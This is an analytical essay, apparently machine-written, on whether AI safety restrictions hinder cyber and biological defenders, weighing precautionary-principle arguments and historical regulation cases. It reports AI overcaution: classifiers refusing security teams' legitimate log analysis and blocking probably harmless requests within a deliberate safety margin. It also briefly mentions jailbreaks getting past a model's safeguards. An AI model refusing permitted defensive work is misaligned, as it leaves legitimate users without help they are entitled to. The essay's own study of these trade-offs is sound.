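# Does Advocacy for AI Safety Restrictions Impede Defences Against Misuse?

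## What the dispute is about

Misuse of artificial intelligence means deliberately using it to do harm, for instance to break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. One way to prevent it is to limit who can build, release or use the most capable AI systems, but such limits sometimes block people defending against misuse. Suppose a security team finds an intruder in its network and asks a commercial AI model to analyse the logs. The team gets a refusal because the logs are full of real attack commands, which the company running the model filters out. The intruder, who may be using a model with no filter, carries on. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a similar problem faced in July 2026 by responders at the company, which hosts AI models for download.

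Critics of the AI safety movement think such cases follow a pattern. Safety advocacy is organised effort to persuade governments, companies or the public to adopt restrictions on AI. The critics say it slows work on defences, because defenders need the same tools as attackers but, unlike attackers, follow the rules. Others answer that restrictions and defensive work complement each other, and that a well-aimed restriction gives defenders time. The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as how far behind an attacker falls without the best model, and partly about blame, which evidence on those facts does not settle.

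### Models, safeguards and dual use

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, code or other output. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). People who download the weights can run the model on their own machines and retrain it, and the developer can't watch or stop them. Most frontier models stay on the developer's servers, and people use them over the internet. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading models in capability, and by July 2026 the security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both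 closed and open models* (2026), put the lag at a few months.

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can add safeguards, which are technical means of stopping the model from helping with harmful tasks. Some safeguards involve training the model to decline such tasks. Others operate outside the model, and the most important of these is the classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it rates as risky.

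Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how classifiers restrict the use of an AI model. Anthropic, an American developer, released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5's classifiers let clearly harmless requests through. They block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as one to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, to miss fewer of the harmful ones. Anthropic calls this band of probably harmless requests the safety margin. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than at any earlier launch and expected users to find it frustrating. When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker model answers instead.

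A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and grades them by how much restricted behaviour they allow. A minor jailbreak allows only behaviour within the safety margin, while a universal one allows a whole class of harmful behaviour.

Some requests are ambiguous because much of the work is dual-use, meaning useful for both harm and protection, so the same request can come from an attacker or a defender. For example, both look for flaws in a program, one to exploit them and the other to repair them. Jaya Baloo, the security chief of the firm Aisle, told Help Net Security in *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that the capability that helps someone write an exploit also helps with incident response and code review. The same difficulty arises in biology. In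 a post on Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic described a classifier that blocks dual-use content as well as clearly harmful content, plus a margin of content that is very likely benign. A classifier works on the text of an exchange, which rarely shows who is asking or what they will do with the answer.

### Five kinds of restriction

In this dispute, a restriction is any measure that limits who may build, release or use an AI capability, whether by law, government order or the developer's own decision. Five kinds matter here, and they affect defenders quite differently.

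Refusals and classifiers act on individual requests and leave the rest of the model available. According to *Behold Mythos!* (2026), Fable 5's refusals and classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, copying the model's abilities into a rival model, and building cutting-edge AI.

In a staged or limited release, the developer gives a model to chosen users first, or only to them. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Mythos 5 went to a vetted group of cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure. Such a scheme is called trusted access when it gives vetted professionals a model with fewer safeguards. It puts approved defenders ahead of attackers, but a defender who is not approved, perhaps because they work for a small hospital, has no more access than a criminal.

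Export controls let a government decide which countries or nationals may have a technology. The United States applied them to both Anthropic models on 12 June 2026. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the country. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Limits on research or data apply at an earlier stage. A rule may forbid certain experiments or the publication of certain results, or a developer may leave detailed data on dangerous viruses out of a model's training. If the limit succeeds, attackers and defenders both lack the capability.

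The broadest restrictions slow or halt AI development itself, through a pause, a ban, or a licence that developers must obtain before training a large model. Ordinary criminals depend on models that others have built, so a halt would deny the next model to criminals and defenders alike. The usual objection that attackers will ignore the rules would therefore apply only to states or companies able to train a frontier model in defiance of the halt.

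Developers mostly adopt classifiers and staged releases voluntarily, whereas only states impose export controls. This affects who deserves the blame when a restriction goes wrong.

### Countermeasures with and without advanced AI

A countermeasure is anything that prevents, detects, reduces or repairs the harm of misuse. A restriction on AI can directly delay only the countermeasures that need advanced AI or are far too slow without it, such as searching millions of lines of code for unknown flaws or reconstructing an attack that consisted of thousands of automated steps. Many other countermeasures go ahead whatever the rules on frontier models, including installing patches, checking who is logging in, replacing stolen passwords, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

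In practice the two are often steps in the same process, and the human step may be the slow one. Baloo, who opposes restricting access to capable models, also describes volunteer maintainers of free software overwhelmed by AI-generated reports of vulnerabilities. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, had announced a month off from reviewing them. Using AI to find more vulnerabilities does little for security until somebody fixes them. AI can help with fixing too, and Baloo expects its largest benefit there.

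### The objection

The argument predates the incidents now used to illustrate it. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen, a venture investor whose firm backs AI companies, dismissed most fears about AI but agreed that it will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He did not think a ban could help, because AI is mathematics and code that free courses teach, and stopping its spread would take a police state. He proposed instead to enforce existing laws against hacking, theft and bioweapons, and to use AI in cyberdefence and biological defence. He reasoned that the same capabilities that make AI dangerous when misused also make it powerful for defenders.

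Andreessen added that the world would be much safer if the effort now going into "the futile prospect of banning AI" went into protection. This is a complaint about diverted talent, and it could be true even if no government ever passed a restriction. His one worked example fits poorly, because it doesn't need advanced AI and no restriction on AI would delay it. To counter AI-generated fakes, he recommended systems that let people verify themselves and real content with cryptographic signatures.

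A month later, Jeremy Howard made a more careful version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly licences to develop them. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that it will never be used for harm. He argued that a regulator who wants a guarantee must therefore keep the full model away from nearly everyone and offer them a narrow, supervised service. But the full model is a file, which people can copy, steal or get through bribery, and an organisation with about $100 million could at that time train its own. The rich and the unscrupulous would end up with the full model, while the rest of society would lack "the same power to protect ourselves".

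Howard favoured rules on risky uses of AI, disclosure when somebody connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and hardening of that infrastructure. He argued that if a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, securing every such printer would be a big job, but a smaller and less intrusive one than policing every computer. He also argued in 2023 that there was time to wait, citing an estimate that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. That argument looks much weaker now that Anthropic, three years later, has described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The same development makes Howard's worry about who gets the full model much more pressing.

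By 2026 the objection had narrowed to cybersecurity and become more practical. Brian Williamson, a technology policy consultant writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), told policymakers to assume that sophisticated attackers will eventually have capable models and that no regulation will bind these attackers. In his view, this leaves policymakers to decide whether defenders have such models too. He wrote that restrictions may at best delay determined hackers and at worst put defenders at a relative disadvantage. He applied this argument to Washington's export controls and its lack of enthusiasm for open models. He also applied it to the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot and so could undermine the use of chatbots to waste attackers' time. His argument was directed at governments and did not mention campaigners.

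Saxe adds that defenders are likely to win an open race because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. He still supports monitoring and abuse detection on closed models. So even a firm critic of restrictive policy may want some safeguards, and the disagreement is over which ones.

### The contrary view

Supporters of restrictions seldom deny that safeguards sometimes hinder defenders. Soon after this happened to Hugging Face, the company wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Supporters argue that precaution and defensive work support each other, mainly because defences take time to build.

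Andrew Ng, a prominent AI teacher and entrepreneur, has long campaigned against AI regulation, but he gave qualified approval to an American executive order of June 2026 that combined oversight of AI with support for defence. The order mandated more defensive work and set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share frontier models with the government. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, Ng (2026) expects easier discovery of bugs to favour defenders eventually, since they can patch what they find. Until then, there is an exposure window in which attackers have a capability and the countermeasure is not yet in place, and Ng accepts "reasonable and proportionate measures" to shorten it.

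When asked for the best case against her position, Baloo said that access controls will not stop the most determined adversaries but can slow the spread of a capability, raise costs and reduce the number of people able to use a new technique quickly. She does not think this outweighs the harm to defenders, and points to the export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which she says mainly delayed defenders. Others would combine several layers of defence. The policy institute IISD, summarising the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, says it emphasises societal resilience, including stronger critical infrastructure and institutions able to respond to new threats, because technical safeguards have serious limits.

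Some defenders of restriction also appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules against delaying protective measures just because there isn't full proof of harm. Bengio and colleagues, without taking a side, write that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and that waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

Both camps think a restriction can achieve delay. Williamson dismisses this as the best it can do, while the other side considers delay the purpose. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how long the delay lasts and whether defenders can use the time if the restriction has also taken away their tools.

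### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. Defenders need the AI capabilities that attackers use.
2. Restrictions on those capabilities reach defenders.
3. The restrictions hinder attackers less than they hinder defenders.
4. Safety advocacy brings the restrictions about.
5. Nothing the advocacy brings makes up for the loss.

Therefore safety advocacy leaves society worse defended against misuse than it would otherwise be.

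The conclusion depends on all five. If defenders could manage with patches, login checks and last year's models, a rule about frontier models would hinder them little. If the rule gave them access to those models, as trusted access is meant to, they would lose nothing. If it hindered attackers more than defenders, it could make society safer despite defenders' complaints. If the restriction would have come anyway, the advocates did not cause the loss. And if the same campaign won funding for vaccines, or a few months' warning that defenders put to use, the gain might exceed the loss. Andreessen's point about diverted talent belongs in this last comparison, as one of the losses.

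A weaker claim, that advocacy sometimes delays a particular countermeasure, does not require premises 3 and 5 and is much easier to prove. It is also much less interesting, since almost any rule delays someone. An example of such a delay does not establish the conclusion above.

The premises must also be true of the same restriction. Refusals by classifiers are good evidence that restrictions reach defenders, and open letters calling for a pause are good evidence that advocates seek restrictions. Together they show that advocacy impedes defenders only if the advocates had something to do with the classifiers. Ng's account of lobbying raises a similar problem. He says lobbyists use science-fiction fears to push burdensome rules, but he also says it took a lot of work to defeat such rules, and a rule defeated before it took effect has not kept a tool from anyone.

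The export controls of June 2026 are the clearest case of a restriction that hurt defenders without a campaign behind it. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 security leaders asked the government to reverse the controls, arguing that they disarmed defenders while a Chinese developer filled the gap. There was also some reason to think that attackers lost little. Anthropic, which had an interest in the result, tested the jailbreak that had alarmed officials and found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The first three premises therefore look fairly strong in this case. But the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic's account of the events mentions no campaign for restrictions. Years of warnings may have made officials quick to act, as a critic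 could reply, but that is a separate claim about the political climate, and the damage to defenders is not evidence for it.

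## The precautionary principle and the cost of delayed defences

The complaint that precaution can delay a remedy predates the dispute over AI. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have debated it for decades, mostly in relation to chemicals, medicines and genetically modified crops. Their debate is mainly relevant to the objection's fifth premise, that nothing makes up for what defenders lose, because it concerns how to weigh the harm a restriction might prevent against the harm it might cause.

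### The weak form and the strong form

The most influential wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty" must not be "used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. This is the weak form of the principle, which removes one excuse for inaction but still lets a government decide on other grounds that a measure isn't worth taking.

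In January 1998, the environmental health network SEHN convened 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, which appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), called for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", without requiring that the harm be serious or irreversible. It also said that whoever proposes the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". SEHN took this to mean that those responsible for an activity must vouch for its harmlessness. This is the strong form of the principle, under which the innovator must first prove safety.

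The strong form is less extreme than it sounds if the proof required is modest. Innovators would have to prove safety to some threshold, not with absolute certainty, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. The argument is then over where to set the threshold. Shifting the burden of proof also gives innovators a reason to investigate their own products. A company that may sell anything until somebody else proves it harmful has an incentive not to look for harm.

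*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) lists four versions of the principle, from mildest to strictest, taken from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. The first is that uncertainty should not rule out regulation. The second adds a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The third requires the best available protective technology unless the innovator shows that there is no appreciable risk, and the fourth prohibits the activity until the innovator has shown this. Anthropic's safety margin for Fable 5 is a voluntary form of the second version. A ban on releasing a model until its developer proves it safe would be a form of the fourth.

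*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the principle to AI under international law, in wording close to Rio's. It argues that the possibility of AI destroying humanity could call for precautionary regulation even though scientists dispute whether the risk exists. It cites an objection by the industry group Chamber of Progress as an example of the attitude that the weak form rules out. The group said that a proposed California safety bill for frontier models would require developers to engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats". Lawyers disagree about the principle's force outside environmental law, and a World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general law.

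The risk of misuse is less speculative, as even Andreessen accepts. It is unclear how much a particular model adds to what criminals and terrorists can already do, and how much a particular restriction takes from defenders. The weak form of the precautionary principle applies to both uncertainties. If officials may act before anyone proves that a model will cause a disaster, they also can't ignore security teams merely because nobody has proved that a refusal led to a break-in.

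### Sunstein's objection

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) criticises the strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive. He does not object to the weak form, which he compares to buying smoke detectors and wearing seat belts.

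Sunstein begins with the harm that regulation can do. It can deprive people of benefits, as when long testing keeps a good drug from patients. It can also push people towards substitutes that have their own risks. For example, a country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Regulation also costs money, which matters because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates that society loses one life for every $7 million to $50 million that regulation costs, though he stresses that researchers dispute the link.

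He works through the case of arsenic in American drinking water. A proposal to cut the permitted level from 50 to 10 parts per billion would have cost over $200 million a year. It might have saved more than 100 lives a year or as few as six. By the most pessimistic estimate of how regulatory spending affects health, spending $200 million would cause perhaps 30 deaths. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also worried that higher water bills would drive people to private wells, which contain more arsenic.

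These harms are uncertain, but so are the harms that the regulation is meant to prevent. The strong form of the principle forbids anything that carries a plausible risk, so it forbids both regulating and leaving things alone. Sunstein calls it paralysing because it leaves an official with no permitted option.

Suppose a developer has a new model that is very good at finding flaws in software. If the developer releases it, a criminal may use it to find a flaw in a hospital's systems and shut the hospital down. Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, the developer must therefore withhold the model until it can prove that this won't happen, which it probably never can. But if the developer withholds the model, the company that wrote the hospital's software may miss the same flaw, and a criminal using another model may find it. Under the same principle, an official who wants the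 model withheld would have to prove that this won't happen, and can't do so either.

Sunstein thinks the strong form of the precautionary principle seems helpful only because people ignore some of the consequences. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and overlook the wider effects of a rule. In cybersecurity, these habits could push people towards restrictions or away from them. A break-in traced to a newly released model makes the news, while nobody can identify the break-ins that defenders would have prevented with a model that was withheld. But a security team knows when a classifier has refused its request, and nobody can count the attackers who gave up after the same refusal.

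The strong form of the principle also forbids releasing the model, so the objection does not support release. Sunstein says he has no replacement principle and asks regulators to consider all the risks at once. For the weak form, he suggests matching the response to the evidence of harm: more research if it is weak, public disclosure if it is stronger, and controls if it is stronger still.

Sunstein may also be attacking a cruder rule than the Wingspread participants had in mind. His quotation from their statement stops before they call for an examination of "the full range of alternatives, including no action". Anyone who examined the alternatives properly would notice the unrepaired flaw in the hospital's software. But the participants did not explain how to choose when every alternative is dangerous, so the problem he raises remains.

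### Resilience and the freedom to innovate

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished between anticipation, predicting and preventing dangers, and resilience, coping with dangers once they appear and recovering from them. He thought that modern societies relied too much on anticipation, because people can imagine countless dangers but rarely know in advance which few will materialise. If they try to prevent them all, they will spend most of their effort on dangers that never come and have less left for those that do. Wealth, knowledge and competent organisations help against almost any danger, including those nobody foresaw.

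Wildavsky also argued that the same things usually bring both safety and danger, so preventing every risky trial also prevents people from discovering safer ways of doing things. A model that finds software flaws, for example, can help both defenders and attackers. Applied to cyberattacks, his approach would put much of the effort into backups, quick repairs and staff who can keep a hospital running without its computers, none of which requires predicting which model criminals will use.

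Wildavsky accepted anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know how to prevent it. Resilience also requires that society survive its mistakes in good enough shape to learn from them. Hospitals recover from ransomware attacks, and other hospitals learn from them. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people before anybody had learned much. His argument is therefore more persuasive against restrictions on cyber capabilities than on biological ones.

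The transhumanist philosopher Max More wrote his proactionary principle as a rival to the precautionary one, and it starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate. Under it, anyone who proposes a restriction must prove the case for it. They should rely on science rather than popular fears, count the harm the restriction itself would do, including lost opportunities, and keep it in proportion to the probability and size of the harm it is meant to prevent. If that means conclusive proof, the rule has the opposite defect to the strong form of the precautionary principle. Officials could almost never show in advance how many attacks a model would make possible, so they could almost never restrict one.

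Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has applied similar ideas to AI. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he defends "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be able to create new things without prior approval, and calls precaution the "mother, may I" approach. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, describes his position as one in which the government would enforce existing laws and encourage industry to regulate itself through "soft law". An R Street Institute paper says policymakers must choose between two defaults, permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) offers a similar choice, between precautionary and proactionary defaults, but acknowledges many hybrids.

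Thierer's principle gives defenders only limited help, because it protects innovators from the state, while most of the restrictions described so far are developers' own decisions. A company that withholds its model or installs a strict classifier is using the freedom Thierer defends. A security team that gets a refusal still has to ask permission, from Anthropic instead of a regulator. Guaranteeing defenders access would require a rule obliging companies to provide it, which would conflict with permissionless innovation.

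Waiting also has drawbacks, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. This became known as the Collingridge dilemma. Thierer reads it as an implicit case for controlling technologies while they are young. Collingridge's own remedy was closer to trial and error, with decentralised decisions and flexible technologies, so that people could learn from mistakes quickly and cheaply.

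For AI, that makes the method of release important. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can loosen a classifier that blocks too many defenders, or tighten one that lets attackers through. No developer can take back weights that people have downloaded. Collingridge's reasoning gives some support to hosting a model, so that the developer can correct its safeguards, before publishing the weights. It gives much less support to a permanent ban, under which nobody would learn how the model affects attack and defence.

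### Gardiner's conditions

Defenders of the precautionary principle have tried to state it in a form that can guide decisions. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a restricted version of the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin leads to silly choices if it is applied everywhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option worth either 7 or 6 with one worth either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because 6 is better than 5, even if the second has a 99 per cent chance of yielding 15.

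Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from the philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody knows the probabilities of the outcomes, or people's estimates of them are very insecure.
2. The decision-makers care little about any gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

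Buying insurance is an everyday example. The premium is a small loss, and it removes the possibility of a ruinous one.

Restricting a cyber-capable model meets the first condition reasonably well, since nobody has reliable odds for how a new model will change the balance between attack and defence. It meets the second less well, because people give up the chance to find and repair flaws, which they care about a great deal. The restriction may not guarantee any minimum either, if attackers can use another model. Gardiner's conditions fit better where the worst case is an engineered pandemic, but only for a restriction that keeps the capability from attackers and does little to hinder vaccines or treatments.

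Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, also objects that the four conditions describe easy decisions, on which maximin and several rival rules agree. The conditions give little guidance when a precaution has serious drawbacks, as restrictions on dual-use models often do. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's rule captures our intuitions about caution and argues that a few practices from navigation capture them better.

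Defenders of precaution also disagree about whether maximin is the right rule to restrict. Some prefer minimax regret, under which you choose the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised a case in which the two rules conflict. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it but would harm the animals that drink from it. The lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5.

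| | The iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the right choice is to do nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the iron. Under minimax regret, the right choice is to add the iron, because someone who adds it can end up at most 5 points worse off than they might have been, while someone who does nothing can end up 7 points worse off. Giving defenders a powerful model is similar in that it might prevent a disaster, has harmful side effects, and might not work. Two people who both consider themselves cautious could therefore disagree about whether to do it.

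### Steel's proportionality test

Steel's reply to Sunstein is more useful here because it applies to precautions that carry serious risks of their own. Steel rejects the easier answer of ignoring risks when the evidence for them falls below a fixed threshold, because the evidence for a precaution's own harms may also meet that threshold. He also rejects the easier answer of considering only the danger that prompted the precaution, because he sees no good reason to disregard plausible and significant harms from the precaution itself.

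His own interpretation has three parts. The first is close to the Rio wording: uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. The second is a template. If an activity could cause a specified kind of harm, and the evidence meets a specified standard, then a specified precaution should follow. Filling in the blanks produces a particular version of the principle. The third part, proportionality, limits how people may fill them in. It consists of two requirements:

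- **Consistency.** The version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- **Efficiency.** Among the precautions that pass the consistency requirement, people should prefer the less costly.

The consistency requirement directly addresses Sunstein's paralysis objection, and Steel's main example is climate change. One version of the principle says to restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible way for it to lead to catastrophe. Greenhouse gas emissions qualify, since climate change could severely harm many millions of people. Steel puts the cost of a carbon tax at 1 to 3.5 per cent of world output by 2050, which he does not regard as a catastrophe, so the tax does not qualify. This version therefore recommends the tax without also recommending against it.

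To choose a version, he first sets a safety target, treats failure to meet it as the harm, and then adopts the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice. For example, a rule might forbid a developer to let outsiders use a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. The target could be that no cyberattack disables hospitals across a whole region, and the standard of evidence could be a plausible way for such an attack to happen.

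The model clearly meets that standard, because a criminal could use it to find a flaw in software that many hospitals run. But the ban meets it too. If Saxe is right about open-weight models, a criminal might have a comparable one within months, and the hospitals' suppliers would have missed the chance to find the flaw first. The same version of the principle therefore supports both imposing the ban and rejecting it, so the ban fails the test. The ban's supporters could demand stronger evidence before counting a danger, but the ban would then pass only if the evidence that release leads to regional attacks were better than the evidence that withholding does.

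A narrower rule does better. Suppose the developer must give the model to the makers of widely used software, including hospital suppliers, several weeks before anyone else. The people most able to repair the flaw can then look for it, and small hospitals get the repairs through ordinary updates. The rule could still conceivably cause a disaster, for instance if a hospital depends on obscure software whose maker isn't on the list. But more would have to go wrong, and the developer can reduce the danger by adding more makers to the list. A standard of evidence somewhat stricter than bare plausibility would count the danger of immediate release and might not count the danger of this rule.

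Efficiency then applies to the remaining options. If a public version with classifiers, combined with trusted access for defenders, meets the target just as well as delaying release to the whole public, Steel would choose whichever costs less, counting defenders' lost time. A wide safety margin would fail the same test if a narrower one stopped as many dangerous requests.

Under the test, a supporter of restriction needs evidence both that misuse could be catastrophic and that the restriction doesn't open an equally plausible route to the same catastrophe. This does not settle the dispute over AI, because whether the ban passes the test depends on how soon attackers get an equivalent model and how much defenders could do in the meantime, which is roughly the subject of the objection's third premise.

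The review of Steel's book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* raises two practical problems. First, Steel never makes clear what counts as a catastrophe, or how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. Second, Steel wants precaution to influence both how scientists assess a risk and how regulators respond to it, so the same possible harm may count two or three times. Something similar could happen with AI if a developer's evaluators overstated a danger to be safe, the classifier team added a margin on top, and a government then imposed its own limits. Sunstein makes the related point that stacking margins of safety can drive people towards more dangerous products.

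### New drugs after 1962

Steel also argues from history that societies have often suffered badly from too little precaution, while relatively few cases show too much of it preventing or delaying a useful technology. One weakness of such a count is that it can miss harms from too much precaution. Doctors can identify the victims of asbestos, but identifying the harm from a medicine that was never developed requires an estimate of what would have happened without the rule that prevented it.

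The economist Sam Peltzman tried to do this for American medicines in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Until 1962, a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and could sell it if the agency didn't object in time. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress also required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to wait for the FDA's approval. Peltzman found that about 42 drugs with a new active ingredient had reached the market each year between 1951 and 1962, compared with about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used a statistical model based on the market's earlier growth to estimate how many would have appeared under the old law, and attributed nearly all of the fall to the new one. After subtracting the money patients saved by not buying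 ineffective drugs, he estimated that the new law cost them as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions would have.

Critics disputed how much of the fall was due to the law. The number of new drugs had peaked in the late 1950s and was already declining in 1962. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas (1978) found that during the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that the American law reduced innovation, but that something else was also reducing it in both countries. The comparison is imperfect because Britain introduced a milder system of safety review in 1964.

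There was also a dispute about what patients had lost, since a count of new drugs doesn't distinguish breakthroughs from drugs that don't work. Peltzman thought the market had already been fairly good at weeding out ineffective drugs. But the 1962 law also led the FDA to review drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, so some of the missing drugs would presumably have been ineffective too.

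Peltzman's result still supports the objection's main point, that requiring proof before release can delay remedies, even if he overstated the size of the effect. The comparison with drugs has become more relevant lately because some officials in the Trump administration wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", according to the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). But criminals would use an AI model, whereas diseases don't use drugs, so holding back a model may prevent harm that has no equivalent in Peltzman's calculation. If criminals get a similar model elsewhere, though, the delay harms defenders more than the comparison with drug approval suggests, because the danger grows while they wait.

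### The catalytic converter

The American Clean Air Act of 1970 had the opposite effect. Congress ordered carmakers to cut emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90 per cent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90 per cent a year later. No manufacturer had a system in production that could do this, and the industry said the deadlines were unworkable. In 1973, after a court told it to reconsider, the EPA granted a one-year delay but set strict interim limits. Most new American cars of the 1975 model year had a catalytic converter, which turns much of the pollution in exhaust into less harmful substances.

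The rule also had another benefit, much larger than most people expected. Lead ruins catalytic converters, so the EPA required many filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, largely because leaded petrol was disappearing, though manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans. Steel complains that people who study the side effects of regulation usually look only for the bad ones. His reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that the fault is in how they apply the method, which can cover both good and bad effects.

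Supporters of strict rules can overstate the success. The carmakers missed the original deadlines, and Congress postponed the full limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide to 1980 and 1981 and relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides. The engineer Eugène Houdry had already developed a converter in the 1950s, but leaded petrol made it impractical. The law may therefore have done more to make companies adopt an existing invention they had little reason to sell than to inspire a new one. Converters also created a new risk, and in 1975 the EPA put off tighter limits because of concern that they were producing sulphuric acid.

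Even so, a strict rule brought a remedy into wide use years before most carmakers would have chosen to install it. Unlike the drug law, the rule let carmakers keep selling cars while they worked on the problem, and they could meet the limits however they liked. Honda met the original 1975 limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide with an engine that needed no converter.

A comparable rule for AI would set a required result and leave developers to find the means. It would have to measure both how often a model helped attackers and how often it refused legitimate defenders. If a government measured only the first, developers could comply most easily by blocking more security work of every kind. Measuring both would give them a reason to invent better ways of telling attackers from defenders. This rule would be harder to enforce than the Clean Air Act, because an inspector can measure the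 carbon monoxide in a car's exhaust but not the intent behind a request for an exploit.

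## When a restriction costs defenders more than attackers

The objection assumes that defenders need the AI capabilities that attackers use, and that a restriction hinders defenders more than attackers. Both assumptions are plausible for attacks on software, but less so for attacks that use biology or exploit people's trust. Much of the relevant theory comes from an earlier debate about whether AI researchers should publish work that criminals could use.

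### Who gains from published knowledge

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generates text, but held back the largest version in case people used it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called its plan to release the model in stages an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker before they tell the public. Critics also borrowed from computer security, arguing that attackers could easily build such a model themselves and that defenders needed to study it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, questioned whether lessons about software flaws apply to AI research.

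They begin with what each side would have known without publication. Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have made the discovery themselves or learned it from other attackers. The same goes for defenders, and a company like Facebook, which employed many AI researchers, was better placed than most attackers to make discoveries on its own.

How well each side can use the knowledge also matters. Attackers gain most when they are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Publishing finished code widens the zone to include people with very little skill.

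A restriction most affects people who can't easily replace the help a model gives them. An intelligence service that can build its own hacking tools loses little when a company blocks requests for exploits, while a criminal gang that depends on the company's model may lose a lot. The claim that restrictions hardly hinder attackers is therefore more plausible for states than for most criminals. Defenders vary in the same way. A large software company can adapt a model of its own, but a hospital's IT department has to use what others sell it.

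Critics of restrictions often add that some other developer will release the capability anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this argument aside when deciding whether to publish, and instead ask what they would want the whole field to do. That makes sense for a norm that most of the field will follow. But if one company restricts its model while a competitor publishes the weights of a similar one, attackers can switch to the competitor's, and the restriction may mainly inconvenience the first company's law-abiding customers.

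### Software flaws, pathogens and trust

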